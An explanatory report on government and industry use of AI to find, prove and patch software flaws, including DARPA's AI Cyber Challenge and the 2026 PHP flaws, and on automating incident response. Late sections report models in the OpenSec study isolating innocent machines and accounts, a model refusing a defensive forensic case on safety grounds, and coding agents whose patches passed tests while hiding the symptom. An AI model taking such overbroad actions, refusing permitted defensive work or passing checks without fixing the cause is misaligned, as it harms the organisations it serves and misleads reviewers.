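# State programmes that use AI to find software flaws and respond to cyber intrusions

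## What are software flaws, and why do governments want machines to find them?

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner did not intend. A flaw in a web server, for instance, may let a stranger read the private files on it or take control of the machine. Governments look for flaws because they run the same commercial and free software as everyone else and want it repaired, and because their intelligence services and armed forces use flaws to get into other people's computers. For decades, finding flaws depended on a small number of highly skilled people. Several governments, and companies that work closely with them, now use AI systems for part of this work. They also use AI in incident response, which means detecting, containing, removing and recovering from an intrusion.

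Software flaws have become the most common way into an organisation's network. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, which pools records from almost a hundred contributors, 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability. The abuse of passwords and other credentials, previously the most common way in, fell to 13%. The records end in November 2025, so the shift had begun before the strongest of today's AI models existed.

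### Basic terms

Official definitions of a vulnerability are broader than the one above. CERT/CC, the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of flaws, includes bad configuration and unexpected interactions between systems in its definition, *Vulnerability*. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, adds weaknesses in an organisation's procedures and internal controls. The narrow definition is enough for state search programmes, which mostly examine code.

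An exploit is code or input that uses a vulnerability to gain access, control or some other effect. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maker, so no patch exists. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), by Google's threat analysts, uses a stricter definition, under which a flaw is a zero-day only if someone maliciously exploits it before a public patch. A flaw that an intelligence agency holds in reserve and never uses is a zero-day under the first definition, but Google's count excludes it.

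Machines have long helped people search for software flaws, mainly through fuzzing, which means feeding a program very many generated inputs and watching for failures. A newer tool is the agent, an AI model that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal, using tools. An agent can read source code, identify a possible flaw, run the program to test for it and try again. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models, and their developers usually keep them on their own servers and control who may use them. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model and run it. The developer cannot take back downloaded copies, and users can remove the model's safeguards with further training.

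### The life of one flaw

Suppose a volunteer maintains a library that opens image files. A library is ready-made code that other programmers build into their own products, and this one is open source, so anyone may read, copy and change it. In 2011 the volunteer adds support for a new image format. Each file in that format begins with the size of the picture, and the new code uses that number without checking it. Ordinary pictures open normally, so nobody notices the mistake. But a file with a false number can make the program overwrite part of its own memory, and someone who prepares the file carefully may be able to take control of the program. Over the next fifteen years, programmers build the library, with its mistake, into browsers, phones and hospital systems. An automated check of the new code before release might have caught the mistake.

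In 2026 a researcher looks for the flaw. Doing this by hand means reading thousands of lines of code and guessing where the author forgot something. A fuzzer may produce the false number by chance, and an AI agent may notice the missing check and build a file to test it. Machines can replace much of the labour of this search. Attackers also have their greatest advantage at this stage, because anyone who finds the flaw before the maintainer hears of it has a zero-day, and the victims have no patch to install.

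A crash alone doesn't show that a flaw is dangerous, though. Someone has to work out whether an attacker could gain anything from it, and busy maintainers set doubtful reports aside. This happened with PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers noticed several bugs in it in 2024 but judged that nobody could exploit them, so the bugs stayed. In 2026 the security company Calif built working exploits with help from AI. Wiz, a security company that shared credit for the discovery, described the necessary chain of steps as "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" (quoted in Krebs, 2026, *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*). On Whittaker's account, proof that the bugs mattered was harder to come by than the bugs themselves, and AI helped largely with that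 proof. Most press coverage instead credited AI with finding the bugs. For example, Forlini (2026) reported in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol played a key role in identifying them.

In the image library example, the researcher writes privately to the maintainer, and the two agree to keep quiet until a patch is ready. This is called coordinated disclosure. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* recommends silence because a public warning with no remedy can give attackers the advantage. When a flaw affects many products, a coordinator may bring in all their makers. Each extra party and week makes a leak more likely, and someone else may find the flaw independently in the meantime. Amazon detected some exploitation of the PHP flaws before the announcement. Whittaker thought that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the bugs themselves,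 and nobody has publicly settled which.

AI makes it harder to keep flaws quiet, especially in open-source projects, where repairs are often made in public. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn scattered public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. The Stack's *NCSC looks to tap fresh blood for Vulnerability Research Initiative* recounts an early case, in which a researcher had a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek compare the repaired and unrepaired versions of a program and quickly had an exploit for the unrepaired one.

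The patch for the image library is a single line that checks the number. A model can easily write such a line, but CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, warned in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that models also propose patches that introduce new faults. The maintainer therefore still has to review and test the change. Once the patch is public, attackers can use it to locate the flaw. In *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* (Greig, 2026), a security researcher said that attackers were listing servers by PHP version and would compare the old code with the new as soon as the fix came out. Greig wrote that most attackers could now build an exploit in under an hour with AI, but gave no measurement to support this. In the same article, an analyst at the security company watchTowr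 reported attacks that used AI-written tools, though none of the attacks had yet succeeded.

Installation is the last stage and often the slowest. Every product that contains the library needs an update, and every owner of the product has to install it. According to CERT-EU, large organisations usually take 30 to 60 days because they must test an update and plan how to undo it if something breaks. Verizon looked at flaws that the US government lists as already being exploited, which ought to be urgent. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

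Meanwhile, attackers have sped up. CERT-EU cites a Google estimate that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus seven days, so exploitation typically comes before the patch. This average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, and most flaws may never interest an attacker. For those that do, finding them faster does not protect a machine whose owner never installs the patch. Only PHP 8.2 and later versions received the October 2026 patches, and the researcher Greig interviewed estimated that about half of all PHP websites run older versions.

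### Why a defensive search also produces offensive knowledge

The researcher who proved the image flaw had a description of the mistake and a file that triggers it. The maintainer needs these to write the patch and check that it works, but an attacker would want them too. So an agency that searches for flaws to repair them also holds a list of ways into other people's systems, and each one remains usable until the last affected system is patched.

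An experiment by CERT-EU shows how attack and defence overlap. Its staff built a group of AI agents that survey a target, look for vulnerabilities, exploit them and then write patches. An attacker's system would follow the same steps, except for the patching. The agents found real flaws in widely used applications, and CERT-EU reported them all to the maintainers. It had used publicly available models and skills that any well-funded adversary already has, and it concluded that hostile states and criminal groups could build something similar, if they had not already done so.

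Once a flaw is found, an attacker still has to turn a file that crashes a program into an exploit that works reliably against a defended target, while a defender has to get a patch onto every affected machine. A patch keeps its value, but an exploit loses most of its value once the targets have installed the patch. That can take a long time if the finder tells nobody. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, cites RAND research that found zero-day exploits stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years after their private discovery. A government that finds a flaw therefore has to choose between disclosing it and keeping it secret. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) puts its outside researchers' findings through a formal "Equities Process" to make this choice, according to Cybersecurity Help's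 *UK's National Cyber Security Centre launches new vulnerability research initiative*.

A company's private source code is also sensitive, because anyone who has it can search it for flaws. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which spies with links to China targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code. They suspect the spies wanted to find new zero-days in products that the victims' customers use.

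### Who searches, and what held them back

Intelligence agencies want flaws for spying, and military cyber commands want them for disrupting an enemy's systems, though both also defend their own networks. Civilian agencies such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warn the public and press organisations to install patches. These roles sometimes overlap. The NCSC, which advises British companies on security, is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, told Cybersecurity Dive that the search for zero-days in China involves "industry, academia, and government".

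Private companies supply much of the capability. AI developers build the models and decide who gets them. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to twelve partners and about forty other organisations for defensive work only. Some security companies sell protection, while others, known as commercial surveillance vendors, sell spyware that relies on zero-days, mostly for phones and browsers. Governments that cannot find flaws themselves can therefore buy access to flaws that others have found. In 2025, for the first time, Charrier and colleagues attributed more zero-day exploitation to these vendors and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

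The maintainers at the far end of the chain may have no connection with any government. Quintin (2026) points out in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source* that PHP depends on a small number of volunteers who maintain it in their free time.

All of them were short of skilled people. To find a subtle flaw, a person has to know a particular product in depth, including the protections its makers have added over the years. According to the RUSI commentary, finding a flaw, confirming it and turning it into a weapon takes months or years in many cases. Because the work is so demanding, an exploit for an unknown flaw in a web browser can cost from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars. The shortage was not easing. The NCSC has its own team for this research, which Computer Weekly describes as lengthy and involved, and it sought outside experts because, in its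 words, "security is improving, and thus VR is getting harder" (VR is vulnerability research).

This is the main reason why governments want machines for the job. AI systems can do several parts of the specialist's work at once, faster and for less money, and the RUSI commentary argues that a country without them will fall below the new minimum for defence. It illustrates the scale with 271 vulnerabilities that Claude Mythos Preview reportedly helped to identify in the Firefox browser, though it adds that nobody had disclosed how severe they were. It also argues for calm, noting that automated hacking tools caused similar alarm in the 2000s but then became standard equipment for both attackers and defenders, and human skill still mattered.

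Now that flaws take less work to find, the labour problem has largely shifted to the people who check and repair them. In January 2026 the cURL project, which maintains a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. In April HackerOne, the largest platform for such rewards, suspended new submissions to its programme for open-source software. CERT-EU blames floods of AI-generated reports in both cases, some genuine and many worthless. Careful filtering helps. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects, though somebody still has to act on those 99. Whittaker notes that bug reports to the PHP Foundation are rising while its number of contributors stays about the same.

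### What outsiders can know

Governments publish a fair amount about their defensive programmes, partly because they need software makers and system owners to cooperate. CERT-EU published its own description of its experiment. The United States has announced enough detail about Gold Eagle, an AI-powered clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, for outside experts to call its promises overblown (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*). But even defensive programmes can go unpublicised for years. The NCSC's outreach to external researchers ran quietly from at least 2019, and many security companies thought it was new when the agency publicised it.

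Offensive programmes are mostly secret. The public learns about them mainly from contracts, budgets and officials who speak to journalists anonymously. A contract shows that an agency bought something, but not whether it works or has been used. A budget line gives only a sum and a label. An anonymous official may know a great deal but may also have a reason to exaggerate, and readers cannot check the official's claims.

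Detected intrusions are another source of evidence. Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They attributed at least ten of the 2025 cases to espionage groups linked to China, more than to groups linked to any other state. The count includes only exploitation that somebody detected and disclosed. The analysts think it understates attacks on routers and similar equipment, where security software rarely runs, and that more careful attackers may explain part of the fall in browser cases. A state that used its zero-days sparingly and hid its intrusions well would barely appear in these figures, so they are a poor guide to which state holds the most zero-days.

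Company claims need care for a different reason. OpenAI called the PHP flaws "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory", and Wiz ranked them among the worst in the history of software. Both had taken part in the work they were praising. In that case other evidence appeared within hours, when the EU, Germany, Japan, Australia, Britain and the Netherlands issued warnings and several governments took their own websites offline before the patch came out. Outsiders have no such evidence for checking a company's claims about a tool it has sold to an intelligence agency.

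## How does an automated system find, prove and repair a flaw?

The US defence research agency DARPA has published far more about its automated systems than most state programmes do. It held two competitions, in 2016 and from 2023 to 2025, for cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find, prove and repair vulnerabilities without human help. Finalists in the second competition had to release their code to collect their prizes. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared all seven finalist systems using this code and the organisers' records. Several of these researchers had built competing systems, including the winner, so their explanation of why it won may be biased. But their least flattering findings apply to every team, including their own.

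### The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

More than 100 teams entered DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas. According to Communications of the ACM, each team's machine ran programs on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA supplied for the contest. The machine had to find flaws in these programs, prove them by attacking its opponents, and patch its own copies. Its score was multiplied by availability, so it lost points if it broke its programs while protecting them. The archived scoreboard, DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, records 96 rounds in just over nine hours.

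One machine found and proved a version of a Sendmail mail server flaw that researchers had long studied because their tools could not find it. The winner, Mayhem, was built by the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure. It later played against people in the DEF CON conference's hacking tournament and finished last of 15. Mike Walker, who ran the programme, had said that "any finish for the machine save last place would be shocking" (DARPA, 2016).

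The 2016 machines worked on small artificial programs and had no language models to help them.

### The task in the AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) with ARPA-H, the US agency for health research. The organisers planted flaws in copies of real open-source projects written in C and Java, such as the transfer tool cURL, the network analyser Wireshark and the document library PDFBox. They wrote most of these flaws by hand, basing them on old ones, so that the flaws could not have been in any language model's training data.

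A system had 12 hours to search a whole project in a "full scan". In a "delta scan", it had six hours to look for flaws that a recent change had introduced, though the faulty code might lie outside the change. *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winning team's patching system, gives the example of a change that only switches on a feature but exposes an old mistake. The systems also received 13 alerts from code-checking tools, five of them false, and had to judge which were real.

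All the projects came from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for continuously fuzzing open-source software. OSS-Fuzz supplies harnesses, which are small programs that pass an input to one part of a project. For the image library in the earlier example, a harness would pass a file to the code that opens pictures. The service also builds each project with sanitizers, extra checks that stop the program as soon as it misuses memory. Without them, a program may overwrite its own memory and keep running with no visible error.

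### Finding candidates

An automated system can start by collecting places in the code that look suspicious. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, typically reports any operation that it cannot show to be safe. Most of these reports are wrong. Theori (2025), the security company that built the RoboDuck system, put its analyser's false-positive rate at around 99.9%. RoboDuck also has language models read the code, one function at a time or in blocks of related files. The models found several flaws that the conventional tools had missed, but also raised many false alarms.

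RoboDuck therefore filters the reports in two steps. A language model first labels each report "likely" or "unlikely" to be real, and the system turns the probabilities of those two answers into a score between 0 and 1. This costs about a tenth of a cent per report. An agent then investigates the highest-scoring 20% by reading the surrounding code, at about 50 cents each. For 10,000 reports the two steps would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 for giving every report to the agent. Real flaws that score below the top 20% never reach the agent.

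Fuzzing doesn't need a list of suspected flaws to start from. A modern fuzzer records which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps the inputs that reach new code, and alters them further. This works poorly when a program rejects almost every input. For example, if the image library unpacks compressed data before it reads the picture's size, random changes will usually corrupt the compressed data, and the library will reject the file before reading the size.

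A language model can read the code, work out the file format it expects and write a short Python script that produces well-formed files. Most of the finalists used models this way to give their fuzzers better starting inputs. When a fuzzer stopped making progress, some systems had a model examine the code the fuzzer had not reached and write inputs to reach it.

Most teams also had models write the triggering input directly, and passed the failed attempts to the fuzzers. Theori sometimes saw a fuzzer start from an attempt that had nearly worked and crash the program before the agent did.

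### Proving the flaw

In AIxCC, a proof was an input that made the program fail when run through a harness. For the image library, it would be the file with the false number. A thorough system runs the input again to confirm the failure, and in a delta scan it also checks that the older version of the program does not fail on it. It then removes duplicates, usually by comparing which functions were running when the program crashed.

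Automated systems can discard valid results when they check that an input causes a crash and when they remove duplicate crashes. One planted flaw in systemd, a core component of many Linux systems, caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some systems ran it only once and discarded valid proofs. In the proxy tool Shadowsocks, five planted flaws were in the same function and differed only by line number, so systems that grouped crashes by function treated them as one.

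This standard of proof was lower than in 2016, when the machines had to attack an opponent. An AIxCC system only had to cause a failure, and turning a failure into a working exploit can take much more work, as the PHP case showed.

### Writing and checking the patch

A program may crash far from the mistake in the code that caused the crash. The image library crashes when it writes past the end of its allotted memory, but the mistake is in the earlier line that accepted the false number. Tracing a crash back to the mistake is called root-cause analysis. Four of the seven finalists made this a separate step, in which an agent reads the crash report and follows the code backwards.

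A model then writes a change to the source code. *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) lists the model's inputs as the full source code, the proof, the harness and a script that tests the program's normal functions. The system applies the change, rebuilds the program, replays the proof and usually runs the functional tests. If any step fails, the model receives the error and tries again.

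Several teams ran further checks on their patches. Some replayed many different proofs of the same flaw, since a weak patch may block one bad file but let a slightly different one through. Others used a second model to check whether the patch fixed the cause of the flaw. One team, Shellphish, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes to look for a way around the patch.

### Three designs

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, built Atlantis. It combined as many methods as it could because different fuzzers and agents do well on different programs. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes three bug-finding modules that ran in parallel, one for C, one for Java and one for both languages. The module for both languages made the heaviest use of language models and produced 84 of the 118 proofs that passed verification in the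 surviving logs. For repairs, Atlantis ran several patching agents built on different principles and stopped when one produced a valid patch.

Buttercup, from the New York security company Trail of Bits, follows a fixed workflow of small steps that its engineers defined in advance, using language models only where conventional tools fell short. According to Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025), the system builds the program, fuzzes it with help from model-written inputs, removes duplicate crashes, and sends each remaining one to a group of seven patching agents. Each agent has a narrow job, such as finding the root cause or working out why the last patch failed. The team avoided the most powerful reasoning models because it expected mid-range ones to be able to handle a well-divided problem.

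RoboDuck leaves much more to its agents. Some of Theori's team had worked on Mayhem and knew fuzzing well, but the team built RoboDuck so that it can prove a flaw without fuzzing. One agent writes a function that turns meaningful values, such as a username, into the exact format the harness expects. A debugger confirms that the values arrive where they should. Another agent can then focus on triggering the flaw. Three different models attempt this at once, and when one succeeds, the system stops the other two. Theori chose this design partly because it would improve without extra work as models improved.

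RoboDuck also starts writing a patch before it has a proof. This saves time and can repair a flaw that is easy to see but hard to trigger, though with less evidence that the flaw is real. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), which drew on interviews with the teams, Theori allowed up to two speculative patches for every patch backed by a proof. Team Atlanta built the same ability into Atlantis but turned it off before the final to protect its accuracy.

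### Scoring

A proof earned up to 2 points, a patch up to 6 and a correct verdict on an alert up to 1. These values fell steadily, reaching half by the deadline, so a patch submitted 45 minutes into a six-hour task was worth about 5.6 points. A team could earn up to 7 more points by correctly linking the proof, patch and alert for one flaw, but a single wrong link turned that bonus into a penalty.

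The organisers then multiplied a team's score on each task by an accuracy factor:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the team's counted submissions that were accurate. A team that was right 90% of the time lost almost nothing. At 50% it lost 6% of its score for the task, at 40% it lost 13%, and at 20% it would have lost 41%. Teams could therefore experiment with little penalty, but flooding a maintainer with bad patches would lower their score substantially.

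A patch counted as inaccurate if it failed to build or to stop the crash, or if it repeated a repair the team had already made. The organisers tested each patch against the proofs from every team, so a patch that blocked only its own team's triggering file could fail.

The accuracy factor decided second place. Theori had more points than Trail of Bits before penalties, but it lost 16.3 points and finished 8.7 behind, so it won $1.5 million instead of $3 million. Most of its wrong patches came in bursts on one or two tasks, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that RoboDuck generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

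### The results of the final

In the scored round, which began in June 2025, the seven systems ran for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the teams together found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Patches took 45 minutes on average, down from two hours in the semifinal a year earlier.

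The table gives the results for the three prize-winning systems. The scores and spending come from Zhang and colleagues. The counts of accurate submissions follow from their accuracy rates, and the last column is spending divided by the number of accurate patches.

| System | Final score | Accurate proofs | Accurate patches | Spending | Spending per accurate patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 392.8 | 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 | about $3,300 |
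| Buttercup | 219.4 | 28 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 | about $2,100 |
| RoboDuck | 210.7 | 34 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 | about $1,600 |

DARPA has published two sets of percentages for the final of its AI Cyber Challenge. In the award slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Carney reports that teams found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%, based on a total of 70. DARPA later corrected the total to 63, which raises the figures to 86% and 68%. The corrected total is better supported, because Zhang and colleagues also count 63 planted flaws in the scored tasks.

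DARPA still mistakenly says in its corrected announcement that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". The 43 flaws they patched were 68% of all 63 planted flaws, but 80% of the 54 that teams identified. DARPA makes the same mistake when it reports that patching rose from 25% in the semifinal to 68%. Teams in the semifinal found 22 of 59 planted flaws and patched 15. The share of found flaws that teams patched therefore rose from 68% to 80%, and most of the improvement came from finding more flaws.

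Counts of the real flaws differ. DARPA reports 18, with 11 patches, and says that maintainers had independently found and repaired one of the 18. Zhang and colleagues, using the competition's database, count 25, with 12 patched. In 14 of the 25, a Java program runs out of memory or stack space (the memory that keeps track of nested function calls). An attacker could use such a flaw to crash a service, but usually not to break into it.

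### Cost per finding

Carney's slides give about $152 as the average cost of one "task success", counting each proof, patch, verdict on an alert or set of links as a success. DARPA's announcement gives the same figure as the average cost "per competition task", but that wording can't be right, because the teams spent $359,000 in total, or nearly $1,000 per team for each of the 53 tasks.

At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes, far more than the number of flaws, so the count probably includes many duplicate proofs. Zhang and colleagues record 2,519 submitted proofs, and one system, Lacrosse, generated more than 1,200 for one flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

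Spending per repaired flaw is a more useful measure. Dividing the $359,000 by the 43 planted and 11 real flaws that teams patched gives about $6,600 each. Seven teams were often repairing the same flaws, so the $1,600 to $3,300 in the table is closer to what one system would cost. That is still low compared with bug bounties, which DARPA uses as a comparison and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But it excludes the cost of building the systems, for which each finalist received $2 million, and the time people spend checking the patches.

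### Simpler tools did surprisingly well

To see how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzers in parallel, without a language model, on the same 63 flaws. These much simpler tools found 34 of them, with 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow stricter formats.

The test conditions helped the fuzzers. The researchers aimed them only at harnesses that could reach a planted flaw, gave them up to six hours, and counted a flaw as found if any of three runs succeeded. The organisers had also deliberately made some of the C flaws easy to find, to test patching and the removal of duplicates.

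The finalists found 22 flaws that the fuzzers missed, and the researchers credit most of that gain to language models. Some of these flaws sat behind compressed data or specially encoded text, which a model can learn to produce by reading the code. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system could use a recent code change to narrow its search. Both the fuzzers and the finalists failed on two flaws in cURL that involved cryptographic calculations, because the models kept getting the calculations wrong.

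In a patching test, Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, used the Claude 3.7 Sonnet model and correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws after receiving a working proof of each. A simple agent specialised for security patched 31. Both had an easier job than the finalists, which had to find their own proofs and share their resources among many tasks. The competition's models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since.

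### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

Claude Code's patches passed every automatic check for 53 of the 63 flaws: the program built, the proof no longer caused a crash, and the functional tests succeeded. Two people reviewed the patches by hand and rejected them for 20 of those 53 flaws. Automatic checks alone would have put its success rate at 84%, but the true rate was 52%. The security agent did worse, with 26 wrong out of 57.

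Some of these patches hid the symptom and left the cause in place. Where a program was stuck in an endless loop, for example, the agent limited the number of repetitions. Others stopped the crash but changed what the program did. One patch to an image library produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, an error that no test covered. Another patch introduced a memory leak.

The finalists' extra checks helped, but wrong patches remained common. Even Atlantis had 6 of its 37 counted patches marked inaccurate. All 11 of Shellphish's patches were accurate, perhaps because it filtered them strictly. The researchers caution that it may also have patched easier flaws.

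Checking patches by hand adds to the cost of automated repair. Model fees for the whole experiment came to about $120 for Claude Code and about $222 for the security agent, and manually checking their patches took two person-weeks.

### Reliability decided the ranking

Atlantis scored nearly 80% more than Buttercup, but much of its lead came after its closest rivals had stopped working. The logs show no activity from Buttercup after the third of the final's seven phases, or from RoboDuck after the fourth. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had 41 accurate proofs to Team Atlanta's 43, but a bug in its patch submission system left it with only 14 points for patches.

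Small faults could have large effects because nobody was allowed to intervene. In a practice round, an overlong filename stopped Buttercup after 3 of 18 tasks, according to Trail of Bits' *DEFCON AIxCC Stage Talk*. When the team later reran the round, Buttercup handled all 18. Atlantis also had failures, and was unavailable for every task based on Apache POI, a Java library for office documents.

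Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that used only basic techniques but ran reliably throughout would have finished in the top three, so the ranking is weak evidence about which design finds or repairs flaws best. The Java tasks allow a somewhat fairer comparison because nearly all of them came in the first two phases, when most systems were still running. On these tasks, RoboDuck scored highest for finding flaws and Atlantis for patching them, even when the POI tasks are excluded.

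### What the released systems have found since

All seven systems are now open source, and DARPA set aside another $1.4 million to get them into use. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, said in the podcast *AIxCC* (2025) that each finalist could earn up to $200,000, in steps of $10,000, by applying its system to critical infrastructure software.

Adoption has been slow. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that more than six months after the competition, the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The code depended on a cloud environment that DARPA had shut down. Atlantis, for instance, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Some teams had released simpler versions or instructions for running their systems locally. Trail of Bits offers a version of Buttercup that runs on an ordinary laptop, and says this version can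 find and patch a planted sample flaw in under ten minutes.

Chin and colleagues, who include members of Team Atlanta, built a common platform that could run any of the systems and limits how much each spends on language models. They moved Atlantis to it first and tested it on eight open-source projects, where Atlantis found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high-severity.

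## How much of the response to an intrusion can be automated?

Patching a flaw does not remove an intruder who has already used it to get in. Removing the intruder requires incident response, which consists of detection, triage (deciding which alerts to pursue), investigation, containment, removal and recovery. AI systems now do much of the sorting and evidence-gathering in the early stages, but they are less reliable in the later ones, where a mistake can shut down a working service or leave the intruder a way back in.

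### Detection and triage

Computers did most of the detecting long before language models existed. Security software checks logins, network connections and running programs against rules that people write and adjust, and raises an alert when something matches. Language models can help interpret logs, but *Next Steps in Cyber Blue Team Automation* (Dijk, Melella and colleagues, 2025) notes that these models need more computing power than older log-analysis methods and tend to be slower. They are more useful for investigating alerts.

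Most alerts are false, and someone has to read them. Microsoft ran a randomised trial of an agent it sells for one part of this work, sorting the emails that employees report as suspicious. In the trial, 167 professional analysts each judged 25 emails, with or without the agent's help. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports that analysts with the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute.

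Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts spent about as long on each email as those who did not. Bono calculated the 6.5-fold gain by assuming that the agent would close every email it judged safe, so that nobody would read those. This assumption accounts for 83% of the gain. Bono also assumed that the agent would make no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and a higher share of malicious emails, the gain fell to 3.1-fold.

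Bono also planted errors to see whether people would catch them. When the agent wrongly labelled a malicious email as safe, analysts who saw the label missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working without the agent. Bono concludes that people add little by rechecking the "safe" verdicts, so the agent might as well close those emails without human review. But the result also weakens the case for relying on human review as a safeguard, at least where the reviewer sees the machine's answer first.

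Agents that detect nearly all real incidents can still raise many false alarms. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97.1% of real incidents but also raised the alarm in 85 of 319 harmless cases.

### Investigation

Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an agent for a university's security centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. Given an alert, the agent looks up the suspicious address, finds which machine contacted it, identifies the machine's owner and drafts a report. Six experienced analysts used it on 108 real alerts between late April and July 2026.

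The analysts reused the agent's text in 91% of their reports, but accepted its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%. Of the 40 alerts the agent called uncertain, the analysts closed 26 as harmless. Fifteen of these had the same cause, a kind of network tunnel that looks suspicious in a log but is ordinary at a university where students run their own devices. The analysts knew this, but the agent could not have found it out with its tools. The analysts chose which alerts to give the agent, so these rates may not hold for the whole queue.

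Claims that AI speeds up investigations often have weaker support. Banstola and colleagues found little beyond marketing material on how commercial agents work. They estimate that the heaviest users cut the time the work takes by 30–50%, but this compares measured times with analysts' recollections of how long it takes by hand. In September 2026 the cybersecurity chief of the US National Security Agency predicted that tasks taking days or weeks would go "much faster" with AI (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*), but no measurements support this so far.

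Harder investigations start from a machine that an intruder has already taken over. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*SecRespond*, 2026) attacked ten cloud machines, copied their disks, and gave 23 models the copies and the security software's alerts. Only 30–40% of the attackers' actions had triggered an alert, so the models had to search the disks for the rest. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, earned 79.0% of the marks for finding and explaining the problems. Conventional scanning did far worse, especially at finding the mechanisms that let an intruder return after a reboot or clean-up. It scored 2.1% on these, while the models averaged 58.8%.

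No model dealt completely with any of the ten machines. The models tended to follow up the alerts and stop there. Opus 4.7 refused one case on safety grounds, so its score covers only nine. A defender would want to know about such refusals before an attack. Developers have since released several stronger generations of models, which would probably score higher.

### Containment

Containment usually means cutting a machine off from the network, blocking an address or disabling an account. Software already does this without human approval. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) describes fixed "playbooks" that isolate or rebuild a machine as soon as a known warning sign appears. These playbooks don't need a language model. An agent could in principle handle cases that no playbook covers, but it would have to judge for itself whether to act.

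*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) tested that judgement by giving four models the power to isolate machines, block domains and reset accounts during simulated intrusions. Each model faced 40 episodes. GPT-5.2 took containment action in every episode and hit at least one innocent target in 82.5% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most cautious, acted in 62.5% and hit an innocent target in 45%. All four identified the real threat when they acted, but they often acted against other targets too. The scoring may have encouraged this, since it took off points for wrong actions, up to a limit, but none for failing to contain the attack.

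Mistakes multiply at national scale because real intrusions are so rare. Suppose a system watches a million events a day, each on a different machine, and ten of them are real intrusions. It catches all ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000

share of flagged machines with a real intrusion = 10 ÷ (10 + 1,000) ≈ 1%

If the system isolates every machine it flags, it cuts off about 1,000 uncompromised machines a day to stop ten intrusions. About 99% of its isolations are therefore mistakes, even though it judges 99.9% of harmless events correctly. For half of its isolations to be correct, its false-alarm rate would have to fall a hundredfold, to about one in 100,000.

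A second check would still leave many false alarms. If an agent as accurate as the one in *SIR-Bench* reviewed all 1,010 flagged machines, it would clear about 734 innocent ones and leave about 266 innocent ones flagged, or about 27 for every real intrusion. Even this assumes that the agent's mistakes are independent of the first system's. Real systems can do better by waiting for more events, since an intruder usually triggers several on the same machine, but waiting also gives the intruder more time.

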